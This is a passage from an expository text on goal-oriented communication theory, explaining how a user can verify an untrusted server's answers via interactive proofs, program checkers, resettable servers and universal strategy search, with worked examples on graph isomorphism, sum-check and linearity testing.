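- a fixed set of instructions that turns each message from the verifier into questions about D, and turns the answers into the prover's next message;
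- a translator that puts those questions into what may be the server's language and decodes the replies.

The user doesn't know which translator suits its server, so it tries one after another. It also has to guess the answer b, which is 0 or 1. The test approves if the verifier accepts the claim that D(x) = b.

Safety follows from soundness. Whatever the translator and the server do, they together act as a prover, and no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim except with negligible probability. The test is therefore safe with every server, and a wrong translator can't lead the user to a wrong answer.

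The strategy being tested must not know the verifier's coin tosses before it has to respond to them, or it could tailor its messages to them. Juba and Sudan use proofs in which the verifier reveals each toss, but they ensure that the strategy sends its message for the round before the toss. If a proof depends on keeping a toss secret, the test must approve only strategies that keep the verifier separate and show their other parts only the verifier's messages.

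Viability requires more than completeness. Completeness means that a convincing prover exists, but the user has only a server. If the server is helpful, some strategy can get correct answers to questions about D from it. The prover may have to do something harder than answer those questions, such as finding a route rather than deciding whether one exists, or counting solutions rather than deciding whether there are any. Completeness therefore gives viability only if the user can do the prover's job by asking a reasonable number of questions about D.

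Occasional mistakes by the server don't prevent this. If the right strategy gets a correct answer with probability 2/3 regardless of what happened earlier, the user can repeat each question and take the majority answer, as in the example with 20 checks.

### Comparing two graphs

The graph isomorphism problem shows how this works. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with some pairs joined by lines, called edges. Two graphs are isomorphic if their vertices can be matched one-to-one so that two vertices in one graph share an edge exactly when their partners in the other do. Suppose the user can't decide whether two large graphs are isomorphic, but the right translator gets correct "yes" or "no" answers from the server.

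When the answer is "yes", the user can extract a matching and check it. For example, let G be the path a–b–c–d and H the path 2–4–1–3. The user looks for a partner for a, then for b, and so on, each time asking whether a matching exists that includes the pairs chosen so far.

| Pairs the matching must include | Server's answer |
|---|---|
| a with 1 | no |
| a with 2 | yes |
| a with 2, b with 1 | no |
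| a with 2, b with 3 | no |
| a with 2, b with 4 | yes |
| a with 2, b with 4, c with 1 | yes |

Only vertex 3 is left for d. The server answers questions about plain graphs, so the user has to build the required pairs into the graphs by marking their vertices. The user attaches four new vertices to each member of the first pair, eight to each member of the second and 12 to each member of the third. The marked vertices then have 4 to 7, 8 to 11 or 12 to 15 neighbours, while every other vertex has at most three. Any matching of the enlarged graphs therefore has to pair the marked vertices as the user intended.

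The user then checks all six pairs of vertices in G against their partners in H. For graphs with 100 vertices, the user asks at most 5,050 questions and checks 4,950 pairs. A lying server can make the extraction fail, but it can't make the check succeed unless the graphs are isomorphic, so the test never approves a wrong "yes".

**When the answer is "no",** the server has no matching to show. Suppose H is now a star, with one vertex joined to the other three. The user secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random, and asks the server whether the result is isomorphic to G. The correct answer is "yes" if the user started from G and "no" if it started from H. Shuffling the labels doesn't change whether the graph is a path or a star, so a server that can solve the problem identifies the right graph every time.

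If G and H are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the user started from. In the example of the two paths, there are 24 ways to shuffle the four labels and 12 different paths on four labelled vertices. Each path results from exactly two shuffles of G and exactly two shuffles of H, so it is equally likely to have come from either. However powerful the server is, it identifies the right graph with probability 1/2. It passes 20 independent rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

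This is much better than hiding one real question among 20 with known answers, where the best deceiver succeeded one time in 21 by lying about the real question alone. Here every round depends on the real question, so a server that lies about it has to pass all 20 rounds. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help the server, because each round uses a fresh coin flip and a fresh shuffle.

For a one-shot goal, the number of rounds should grow with the size of the graphs. With n rounds, the chance of a false approval is 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible. The user also needs some margin because it will try many translators, and each try gives a deceiver another chance to win approval.

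The coin has to stay secret from the translator as well as from the server. If the translator could read the coin, it could give the right reply itself and pass every round, even if the graphs were isomorphic and the server sent nothing.

### Why both answers need proofs

Suppose the user could check only a "yes". If the graphs weren't isomorphic, the user would try one translator after another and never obtain a matching. It couldn't conclude that the answer was "no", because it would see the same failures if it hadn't yet found the right translator or if the server were useless. Sudan describes a failed proof as ruling out only the combination of a translator and an answer, so the user learns that at least one of them is wrong but not which one.

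So the test would be safe but not viable for questions whose answer is "no". To be viable for every question, it needs a proof of the correct answer, whether that is D(x) = 1 or D(x) = 0. The server must be able to supply both kinds of proof using only the ability to answer questions about D.

The van example shows that this is a real restriction. A server that can determine whether a short enough route exists can also help the user find one, because the user can ask whether any such route includes particular roads. But in the early 1990s, nobody knew how a server with only that ability could prove that no short enough route exists.

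### The PSPACE boundary

Juba and Sudan's result about PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, shows which problems this approach can work for. A typical one is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. There are far too many lines of play to write down, but a computer can go through them one at a time and reuse its memory. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into it, so a server that can solve one PSPACE-complete problem can in effect solve every problem in PSPACE.

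**Theorem.** For every PSPACE-complete problem, some efficient user gets correct answers from every helpful server. For a problem outside PSPACE, no user does.

If the server can solve a PSPACE-complete problem, the user can also get answers to easier problems in PSPACE by translating the questions into instances of that problem. "Efficient" means running in time polynomial in the length of the question, although the polynomial may depend on the server.

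The positive half relies on Adi Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE, which means that the claims with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can decide using a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir built on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a sum with an enormous number of terms.

The formula "x or y", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), has three satisfying assignments, all but x = y = 0. The polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over the four assignments is 3. Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol uses these values to catch lies. To keep the numbers small, the protocol does all arithmetic modulo 101, which means it keeps only the remainder after dividing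 by 101.

Suppose the server claims the sum is 4. The user asks it to leave x as a variable and sum over y alone, which should give a polynomial in x. The true polynomial is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the server can't send it without contradicting its claim. It has to send a false one, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4. The user then picks a random value for x, say 37, and asks the server to justify its polynomial's value there. The user then repeats the process with y.

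| Variable | Server sends | Truth | User picks | Server must now defend | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x + 1 | x + 1 | x = 37 | 75 | 38 |
| y | y + 37 | 65y + 37 | y = 50 | 87 | 55 |

No variables are left, so the user computes g(37, 50) itself, gets 55, and rejects the claim.

The server avoids detection only if one of its false polynomials agrees with the true one at the value the user picks. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 values, so the chance over both rounds is at most 2/101, or about 2%. With n variables, polynomials of degree at most d in each and a prime p in place of 101, the chance is at most nd/p. The user can make this chance tiny by choosing a large prime, which must in any case be larger than the biggest possible sum. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, but the conversation takes only 100 rounds.

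If the server proves that the sum is 0, it has proved that the formula can't be satisfied, which has no obvious short evidence. To reach all of PSPACE, the protocol has to handle statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", which describe who wins a game. It replaces "for every" with a product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there is" with the expression used for "or". These products can double the degree at every step, so standard versions of the proof add rounds that lower it by replacing x² with x, which has the same value at 0 and 1.

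This gives safety. For viability, some strategy has to produce the prover's messages with the server's help. Each bit of those messages is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the third binary digit of a certain coefficient is 1. A computer can answer this in polynomial memory by adding up the terms one at a time, so the question is in PSPACE and translates into an instance of D. A strategy can therefore use a server that helps with D to compute the prover's messages one bit at a time.

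In Juba and Sudan's 2007 draft, the user also starts computing the answer on its own while it searches for a translator. This fallback takes exponential time, but it guarantees that the user eventually stops with an answer even if the server never helps.

### Why no user gets beyond PSPACE

For the negative half, suppose that a user gets correct answers to D from every server in a class that contains the hybrids. The theorem on hybrid servers then implies that the user's answers are reliable with any server. The 2007 draft allows an error probability of 1/3 and shows that D must be in PSPACE, as follows.

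1. With some helpful server, the user takes p(n) steps on average for a question of length n, where p is a polynomial. It takes more than 6p(n) steps with probability at most 1/6, since otherwise the average would be higher.
2. Now imagine a server that chooses its messages only to make the user stop quickly. The user stops within 6p(n) steps with this server at least as often as with the helpful one, so with probability at least 5/6.
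3. The user's answer is wrong with probability at most 1/3. It therefore stops in time with the right answer with probability at least 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2, which is more than its chance of stopping with the wrong one.
4. A computer can work out these probabilities in polynomial memory by going through all possible messages and coin tosses up to step 6p(n), one branch at a time. The more likely answer is D(x), so the computer has solved D in polynomial memory.

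The impatient server in step 2 has no information about D. A user that accepts only good evidence must still get the right answer from this server when it stops, which is possible only if a computer with polynomial memory could find the evidence itself.

Sudan warns that the argument forces the user into only finitely many mistakes, because the hybrid that deceives the user on one question may help it with all longer ones. The theorem rules out a user that is right about every question with every helpful server, but not one whose mistakes with each server eventually end.

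A user that understood and trusted its server completely would not face this limit, because it could accept the server's answers even to problems that no computer can solve, if the server somehow had them. Juba and Sudan suggest that detecting viruses and filtering spam may be such problems. If so, a user can't expect to verify everything that a good server could tell it.

### What the boundary assumes

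Both halves of the theorem hold without unproved assumptions, but the theorem is valuable only if PSPACE and BPP differ, which has not been proved. BPP is the class of problems that an efficient computer with random choices can solve alone. If the two classes were the same, the user would never need a server for these problems, and Juba and Sudan concede that the user's apparent gain might be an illusion. Their lower limits on the user's running time also assume that the classes differ.

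Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a mathematical relative of P versus NP, the problem of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result shows that additions and multiplications alone can't compute, in polynomially many steps, the permanent, which is a quantity computed from a table of numbers. A computer can also manipulate individual bits, so the result doesn't separate PSPACE from BPP.

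The two companies also announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of simple logical conditions. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, these algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow such algorithms must be, but wouldn't settle whether P equals NP. They may make a server's help with such problems less valuable, but they don't affect the PSPACE boundary. Even a proof that P equals NP would leave open whether PSPACE contains harder problems.

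### Servers of limited power

Few designers will have access to a server that can solve PSPACE-complete problems. A server that can solve only the user's own problem D is more realistic, but the test then works only if being able to solve D is enough for the server to act as the prover.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1994), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, call a proof competitive if its prover can run in polynomial time, given correct answers to questions about D. Viability requires such proofs. A universal user for all servers that help with D exists exactly when both the "yes" and the "no" answers have competitive proofs. If both do, the user can run them as described above. Conversely, if a universal user exists, it can serve as the verifier, and a server that only answers questions about D can serve as the prover. Juba and Sudan prove the corresponding statement for users with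 very little memory.

The two papers from 1994 give the following picture of what was known then.

| Problem D | Competitive proof of "yes" | Competitive proof of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-complete problems | known | known |
| Complete problems for P^#P (solvable efficiently with the ability to count solutions) | known | known |
| Graph isomorphism | known | known |
| NP-complete problems, such as the van's route | known | not known |
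| Quadratic residuosity | not known | known |

For NP-complete problems, the sum-check protocol can prove that the answer is "no", but its prover has to count solutions. Arvind and colleagues mention a prover that only needs to determine whether the number of solutions is odd or even, which still seems harder than deciding whether a solution exists.

Quadratic residuosity is the question of whether a number x is a square modulo N. For instance, 2 is a square modulo 7 because 3² = 9, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The obvious proof of a "yes" is a square root of x, but every known proof requires the prover to factor N, and Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no way to do that using only answers about whether numbers are squares. The proof of a "no" resembles the one for graphs. The user picks a random r, secretly chooses either r² or xr², and asks the server whether the chosen number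 is a square. If x isn't a square, a correct answer shows which number the user chose. If x is a square, both numbers are random squares, so any server passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Some of these gaps may be impossible to close. Bellare and Goldwasser prove that some problem in NP has no competitive proof, under an assumption about computations that take doubly exponential time. A server that solves such a problem perfectly might still be unable to convince a user that doesn't trust it. The designer then has to require a more capable server, narrow the class of servers (one that can't remember its earlier answers is easier to check), or change the goal.

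In their draft, Juba and Sudan use the last approach for servers that can solve only some questions, perhaps because they have accumulated useful facts over the years. The questions come at random from a fixed distribution, and the user collects certificates, such as routes, instead of answers. With the right translator, the server supplies a valid certificate for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the questions, where p is a polynomial. The user tries a translator on a batch of questions, keeps it if it yields certificates at half that rate or more, and otherwise moves on to the next.

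For example, if the right translator works for 10% of the questions, it will produce about 100 certificates in a batch of 1,000, and a threshold of 50 will almost never reject it. The user checks every certificate, so a bad translator can pass only by producing enough valid ones to meet the threshold. But the user has to give up on "no" answers, and many questions go unanswered.

### A user with very little memory

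A server with ordinary computing power can be useful if the user is weak enough. Juba and Sudan imagine a handheld device that tries to solve a large optimization problem with the help of an unfamiliar server within radio range. The device runs in polynomial time, but its working memory grows only as fast as log n, where n is the length of the input, which is enough for a few counters and pointers. The server only has to solve problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

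They show that a universal user exists for the hardest such problems, such as linear programming. Their test uses a proof system by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum whose verifier needs very little memory. The test is viable because finding the prover's next bit is itself a problem that can be solved in polynomial time, so the device can translate it into a question for the server. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, calls proofs "doubly-efficient" when the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time. The thesis *Delegating computation reliably* gives a protocol in which the verifier's work is linear in the input's length, polynomial in the depth of the computation (the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before), and only polylogarithmic in the computation's total size.

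Juba's survey describes a simpler test, in which the user obtains the full history of the computation and checks random steps. The history lists the contents of every memory cell after every step. Whether a given cell holds a 1 after a given step is a polynomial-time question, so the user can translate it into the server's problem and obtain the history one symbol at a time. In the usual model of a computer with a tape, a cell's new content depends only on what it and its two neighbours held one step earlier. To check one symbol, the user needs to remember only those three earlier symbols and its place in the history.

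Suppose the computation takes 10,000 steps and uses 1,000 cells (these sizes are invented). The user asks for the full history, all 10 million symbols in order. After each step, the user secretly picks one cell, remembers the symbols around it, and checks that the cell has the right content after the next step. The user also compares the start of the history with the question x. If the history begins correctly but ends with a wrong answer, at least one symbol doesn't follow from those before it. On each pass through the history, the user catches that symbol with probability at least 1/1,000. After about 13,800 passes, the chance of having missed an error every time is about one in a million.

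The user must always ask for the whole history in the same order. If the user asked only for the symbols it meant to check, a server could invent four that fit together without making them fit the rest of the history.

The example also shows how much time the user may need in order to save memory. The user needs a 24-bit pointer, a few more counters and a handful of symbols instead of 1,000 cells, but reads about 138 billion symbols to check a computation of 10,000 steps. A user with enough memory would do far better to run the computation itself.

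In 2009, Juba and Sudan left open how much a user with so little memory could do with help from a more powerful server. Such a user can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because even users with more memory can't. A construction by Anne Condon gives every problem in PSPACE a proof that such a user can check. But Juba and Sudan didn't know how the user could get the prover's messages from a server that only answers questions about the problem, because working out what to ask might take more memory than the user has.

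## Building the test for servers that cannot remember or can be reset

Interactive proofs protect the user against every server, including one that bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, but they can't help the user solve problems outside PSPACE.

Many real servers can't plan in this way, because they answer each question separately and keep no record of it. If the test only has to be safe with such servers, the user can compare the answers to related questions, knowing that the server can't adjust one answer to fit another.

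The handheld device that checks a computation of 10,000 steps on 1,000 cells had to read about 138 billion symbols, because it could only read the whole history in order, again and again. Suppose instead that the server always gives the same answer to a question such as "What does cell 417 hold after step 2,305?" The device can then ask for each symbol and the three it depends on in four separate questions. Checking the entire history this way takes about 40 million questions, and the device is certain to find any symbol that doesn't follow from those before it.

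### Program checkers

Computer scientists had studied this kind of checking well before the theory of goal-oriented communication, as a way to deal with buggy software. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, called the tool a program checker. A checker for a problem D is an efficient algorithm with random choices. It receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to solve D. It can run P on any inputs it chooses, but it can't look inside. It has to meet two conditions:

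- If P is correct on every input, the checker almost always accepts P's answer on x.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker almost always rejects it.

These conditions play the same roles as viability and safety. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) gives a version in which the checker outputs the answer itself or "fail".

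The second condition covers every program, but a program here is a fixed function, so its answer to a question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before. The soundness of an interactive proof also covers provers with memory. So if a server that solves D can prove both its "yes" and its "no" answers, the proofs give a checker for D, as the test with shuffled graphs does for graph isomorphism. But a checker may be useless against a prover with memory.

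### A test that memory defeats

A simple test on strings of bits shows the difference. Let x + y be the sum of two strings, added position by position without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0 and 110 + 011 = 101. A function f that turns each string into a single bit is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The linear functions are those that output 1 when the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd, and 0 otherwise.

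Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test picks x and y at random, queries f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and accepts if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). It never rejects a linear function (*On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, 2024). According to a theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a function that passes with probability at least 1 − ε agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. A function that differs from every linear function on at least a quarter of the inputs therefore passes with probability at most 75%.

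One such function outputs 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1. It outputs 0 for the strings 10 and 01 but 1 for their sum, 11, so it fails when the test picks those two strings. It passes for 10 of the 16 possible pairs of two-bit strings.

Now suppose a server with memory answers f(x) and f(y) by tossing a coin, then gives their sum as its third answer.

| Server | Passes one trial | Passes 20 independent trials |
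|---|---|---|
| Any linear function | 100% | 100% |
| "Are the first two bits both 1?" | 62.5% | about 0.008% |
| Any fixed function that differs from every linear one on a quarter of inputs | at most 75% | at most 0.3% |
| Coin tosses, with the third answer made to fit | 100% | 100% |

For fixed functions, more trials catch smaller faults. *Quantum tests for the linearity and permutation invariance of Boolean functions* (2011) puts the number needed at around 1/ε, where ε is the smallest fraction of inputs on which the function differs from any linear one. To keep the chance of missing a fault at 0.3% when ε is only 5%, the user needs about 113 trials instead of 20.

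More trials don't help against the server with memory. It only has to keep track of its place in the trial and the sum of its answers so far, which takes five states. Changing the order of the three questions doesn't help either, because each of the three strings is the sum of the other two.

Mixing the questions from all 20 trials together would not stop a server with a better memory from passing. If the strings are 100 bits long, the 40 that the user picks at random are almost certainly independent, meaning that none is a sum of others. Some linear function then matches whatever bits the server gives for them. A test that rejected those answers would also have to reject an honest server that computes that function.

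When the server is a fixed function, passing the test is also evidence about answers the user hasn't asked for yet. Suppose f differs from a linear function on 5% of inputs, and the user wants the linear function's value at x. The user can pick a random y and add f(y) to f(x + y). A theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* implies that the sum is right with probability at least 90%, even if f(x) is wrong. With the coin-tossing server, 20 passes give no information about the next two answers.

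The linearity test isn't a complete checker, because a server could compute the wrong linear function. Checkers for hard problems use related but more elaborate tests. If a computation takes exponentially many steps, the user can't go through the history symbol by symbol, and random samples would probably miss a single wrong symbol. The solution is to encode the history as the values of a polynomial, so that changing one symbol changes most of the values. The user then tests at a few random places whether the server's answers come from a polynomial of the right kind. Babai, Fortnow and Lund devised a test for this in 1991.

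### Using a checker with an unfamiliar server

Goldreich and colleagues turn checkers into tests for an endless goal in which the world sends the user one question after another about a problem D₀. The server solves some problem D that is computationally equivalent to D₀, which means that efficient translations exist in both directions. It answers every message with a bit that says whether the answer to D is "yes" for that message. The user knows neither D nor the translation. For each translator it tries, it does the following:

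1. It runs a checker for D₀ on the world's question x.
2. Whenever the checker wants to run its program on an input, the user translates that input into questions for the server.
3. It converts the server's replies into an answer to D₀ and gives this to the checker as the program's output.
4. The test approves if the checker accepts.

With the right translator, the server and translator together make a correct program for D₀, so the checker accepts and the test is viable. No grace period is necessary, because such a server is right from the first round. (If the checker occasionally rejects a correct program, the user has to repeat the check more often in later sessions.)

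The translator and server together act as a fixed function as long as neither remembers anything, even if the translator is wrong or the server is useless or hostile. The checker can handle any fixed function, so the test is safe with every memoryless server. The translator must also be memoryless, because if it adjusted its output to earlier questions, it could make the answers fit just as a server with memory could.

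A memoryless server may still toss coins and give different answers to the same question. The user can record each answer and reuse it whenever the checker repeats a question. The server then behaves like a fixed function chosen at random, and the checker's guarantee holds whichever function is chosen.

These tests go further than interactive proofs because checkers exist for EXP-complete problems. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps, and it contains PSPACE. One EXP-complete problem is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess, generalized to boards of any size and with no limit on the number of moves.

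The proof that no user can solve problems outside PSPACE doesn't apply here, because its impatient server adapts each message to the conversation so far, and a memoryless server can't do that.

Later in the same paper, Goldreich and colleagues describe the sensing functions from this example as safe with any server. That seems to be a slip, since in the example they claim safety only with memoryless servers. If the stronger claim were true for an EXP-complete problem, the checker would be the verifier in an interactive proof, and the problem would be in PSPACE.

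### Resetting a server before each question

A server that answers every question correctly in a single reply is a special case of a helpful server. Others may need several rounds of conversation, or make some mistakes before they answer reliably, and they generally need memory to do either. If the user can erase that memory, a checker may still be enough.

A server is resettable if a special message from the user returns it to its initial state. Goldreich and colleagues call a class of servers uniformly resettable if the same message resets every server in it. The servers can otherwise differ in any way, including in their initial states.

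Knowing the reset message in advance matters for safety because the user will try strategies meant for other servers. If one of those sent the wrong reset message, the actual server would keep its memory, but the checker would treat it as memoryless. A reset message that varies between servers can still help recover a stuck server, but it doesn't seem to be enough for this construction.

Suppose that D₀ has a checker, and that each server in a uniformly resettable class helps some efficient user to solve D₀ with a bounded expected number of errors. Suppose also that a program can list the servers and compute their error bounds. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a single user then succeeds with all of them, and that it runs in polynomial time with each. Their proof uses resets to make each server act like a memoryless one. For every question q that the checker asks, the user

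1. resets the server;
2. begins a practice session, as though the world had just sent q;
3. follows a strategy that may suit this server until that strategy is about to tell the world its answer;
4. keeps the answer from the world and passes it to the checker.

Each practice session starts the server in the same state and uses the same strategy, so the server's answer can't depend on any earlier question. The practice sessions don't affect the world, because in this goal the world communicates only with the user. This wouldn't be true of a printer, because resetting it doesn't restore the ink it has used.

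Resets also help while the user is still searching for a strategy. If a wrong strategy leaves the server in a bad state, the next reset clears that state, so it can't interfere with later strategies.

A server that makes mistakes at first can make them again after a reset. For example, if it always answers its first few questions at random, the first session after every reset is useless. The user therefore runs many practice sessions after each reset, all on the same question, and takes the majority answer. The server's error bound covers these sessions because the world could also ask the same question repeatedly.

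Goldreich and colleagues use 3b practice sessions, where b is a bound on the expected number of errors, and state that the majority is wrong with probability at most 1/3. For this, 3b sessions are too few. If b is 10 and, after a reset, the server makes 16 errors with probability 60% and none otherwise, the expected number of errors is 9.6, but the server gets the majority of 30 sessions wrong 60% of the time. The claim would hold if the server never made more than b errors, since at least 2b of the 3b answers would then be right.

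Using 6b sessions fixes the argument. The majority can then be wrong only if the server makes at least 3b errors. That is at least three times the expected number, so the probability is at most 1/3.

The risk of a wrong answer also has to shrink from one session to the next, so that the expected number of errors over all sessions is finite. In session i, the user therefore repeats the procedure O(log i) times (at most proportional to log i), with a new reset each time, and takes the majority result. This reduces the risk for each answer to 1/(i + 1)². These risks add up to about 0.64 over all sessions, so if the checker asks one question per session, the expected number of wrong answers is less than one. A checker that asks q questions per session needs additional repetitions, in proportion to log q, to keep the same total.

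With b = 10 and 60 practice sessions after each reset, the cost for a single question grows as follows.

| Session | Risk allowed | Resets | Practice sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 5 | 300 |
| 99 | 1 in 10,000 | about 120 | about 7,200 |
| 9,999 | 1 in 100 million | about 270 | about 16,000 |

Because the sessions keep getting longer, no fixed limit on the number of rounds holds for all of them, so the test isn't quite strongly safe. It is weakly safe with every server in the class, which is enough for the user to succeed but gives no bound on the number of errors. Goldreich and colleagues note that such a bound is possible in many natural cases, for instance if the questions grow too, with the size of question i at least proportional to log i.

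### When the server remembers anyway

If a reset fails, the server can adapt its answers, and the test is no longer safe. The checker's verdict does not reveal the failure, because a server that ignores the reset and adapts its answers to fit gets the same approval as an honest one.

A reset may also be only partial. A server might clear its working memory but keep a log on disk or notes on another machine. A clock that the reset doesn't touch would let the server guess how far the user has got. Even a very small leak can do harm, since five states are enough to pass every trial in the linearity test.

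The user can look for hidden memory by asking the same question before and after other questions and comparing the answers. This exposes a server that isn't built to keep its answers consistent, or whose state drifts, but not one that stores its earlier answers and repeats them. Hidden memory isn't always harmful, since a server that stores correct answers to return them faster still behaves like a correct program.

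The safest course is for the designer to control the reset instead of asking the server for it. If the server is software, the user may be able to start a fresh copy for each question, with no network connection or shared storage. If the server is a company's remote machine, the user has only the company's word that the reset happened. In that case an interactive proof is better where one exists, since it makes no assumption about the server's memory. Soon after the idea of program checking appeared, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) addressed the problem of adaptive programs in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*.

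Some goals, such as storing the user's files, need a server that remembers, so a reset would destroy the service. Memory checkers, which Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa study in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, deal with this case. The user keeps a small amount of trusted storage and sends its instructions through the checker. After each instruction, the user gets either the correct value or a report of failure, with high probability, even though the server is unreliable.

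### How far checkers go beyond proofs

If a server has unlimited computing power, a user can check a larger class of claims when the server can't remember. An efficient user can check exactly the claims in PSPACE with a server that remembers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the user can check exactly the claims in NEXP if the server's answers are fixed in advance. NEXP contains all of EXP and consists of problems whose "yes" answers have solutions that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to verify.

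A test needs more than this, because the server may solve only the user's own problem. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) reports that any problem with a checker must lie in NEXP, and so must its complement, the problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

| Problem D | Proofs of both answers, safe with any server | Checker, safe with memoryless servers |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-complete | exist | exists |
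| EXP-complete | exist only if EXP = PSPACE | exists |
| NP-complete, such as the van's route | not known in 1994 | not known in 2015 |

The entry for EXP-complete problems is the evidence for a gap between checkers and proofs. If such a problem had an interactive proof, it would be in PSPACE, and so would every other problem in EXP. Goldreich and colleagues wrote in 2011 that EXP is widely believed not to be contained in PSPACE, but they did not prove this, so the gap rests on a conjecture.

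P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without randomness, lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXP. P and EXP are different, which proves the weaker claim that PSPACE is larger than P, EXP is larger than PSPACE, or both. If EXP equaled PSPACE, then PSPACE would contain problems outside P, and a user without randomness could gain from the proofs. If PSPACE equaled P, such a user could solve every problem in PSPACE without help, but checkers would provably work for more problems than proofs do. The argument doesn't extend to users who can make random choices. Williams noted in 2011 that no one had ruled out that such a user could solve every problem in NEXP efficiently without help.

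NP-complete problems are no harder than EXP-complete ones, but the server that answers the checker's questions is also weaker, which explains the last row of the table. A server that solves an EXP-complete problem can work out any part of its own computation's history when the user asks, while a server that only decides whether a short enough route exists may not be able to produce the evidence for a "no".

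### Knowing that one of several servers is honest

The designer may instead be able to promise that at least one of the servers is honest. Hirahara considers a user with access to two fixed functions, at least one of which solves D correctly on every input, and defines a selector as a method for getting the right answer from them. If the two functions agree on x, their answer must be right, so the user only has to settle disagreements.

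This is easy for the van's route. Suppose one server says that a route under 300 kilometres exists and the other says that it doesn't. The user builds a route by asking the first server about particular roads, then adds up the distances. If the total is under 300 kilometres, the answer is "yes". If the first server can't lead the user to such a route, it isn't honest, so the other one must be, and the user can rely on the answer "no" without a proof that no such route exists.

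Selectors also exist for some problems that probably have no checkers. Hirahara constructs a selector for the hardest problems in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with the help of a server for NP. These problems have no checker unless EXP^NP equals NEXP.

With more than two servers, the user groups them by their answer to x, runs a contest between one server from each group, and removes the loser. The user repeats this until only one group remains, which takes at most 49 contests for fifty servers.

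The same reasoning works for a single memoryless server and a list of 50 possible translators. Each translator, combined with the server, makes a candidate program for D, and if one translator suits the server, at least one candidate is honest. For the route problem, the user tries to extract a route with every translator and answers "no" if all of them fail. If the right translator isn't on the list, the user will answer "no" even when a short route exists, and will get no sign of the mistake.

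## Using the test to find a strategy that works, and what the search costs

A user can learn from a test that its current strategy isn't working, but not which strategy would be better, so it still has to search. The simplest search goes through a list of strategies and keeps each one until its test rejects. Goldreich and colleagues prove that this succeeds for compact goals if the tests are safe and viable. The search can be extremely slow, though, and for some server classes no user can do much better.

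### The universal user for endless goals

The designer needs a program that lists the allowed strategies as U₁, U₂, U₃, … and supplies a test U′ᵢ and a grace period of Bᵢ rounds for each. The list may be infinite. The user starts with U₁ and treats every strategy Uᵢ in the same way:

1. Follow Uᵢ for Bᵢ rounds and ignore any rejections.
2. Continue with Uᵢ for as long as its test approves.
3. At the first rejection, switch to Uᵢ₊₁ and go back to step 1.

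Without the grace period, the user might abandon the right strategy because of failures that an earlier strategy caused.

**Theorem.** Suppose that every test on the list is weakly safe with its strategy and every server in the class. Suppose also that for every server in the class, some strategy on the list has a test that is strongly viable with that server. Then the class has a universal user.

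To prove this, first assume that viability holds with certainty. Let Uⱼ be a strategy whose test is viable with the actual server, so the test never rejects after its grace period. If the user reaches Uⱼ, it stays with Uⱼ forever, whatever state the earlier strategies left behind, because viability holds from every starting state.

Suppose that a run fails. If the user had settled on some strategy Uᵢ, the rest of the run would be an ordinary run of Uᵢ with the server. That run would also fail, because whether a compact goal is achieved doesn't depend on any finite number of initial rounds. By weak safety, the test would then reject infinitely often with probability 1, and the first rejection after the grace period would make the user switch. So in a failed run the user leaves every strategy it tries. But then it must reach Uⱼ, which it never leaves. This contradiction shows that the run succeeds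 with probability 1.

The search adds little to the user's work in each round. Apart from producing the list, the user never does more computation in a round than the most demanding strategy it has tried would require. If every strategy on the list runs in polynomial time, the universal user does too, although the polynomial depends on how far down the list it has to go.

### Why the user returns to earlier strategies

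Strong viability only guarantees that the user stays with the right strategy with probability at least 2/3, so a user that never returned to a strategy it had left could fail with probability up to 1/3. Goldreich and colleagues have the user try U₁, then U₁ and U₂, then U₁, U₂ and U₃, and so on, so that every strategy comes up infinitely often. If Uⱼ is the right strategy, the probability that the user leaves it on all of the first k visits is at most (1/3)ᵏ. This tends to zero as k grows, so the user eventually stays with a strategy that works.

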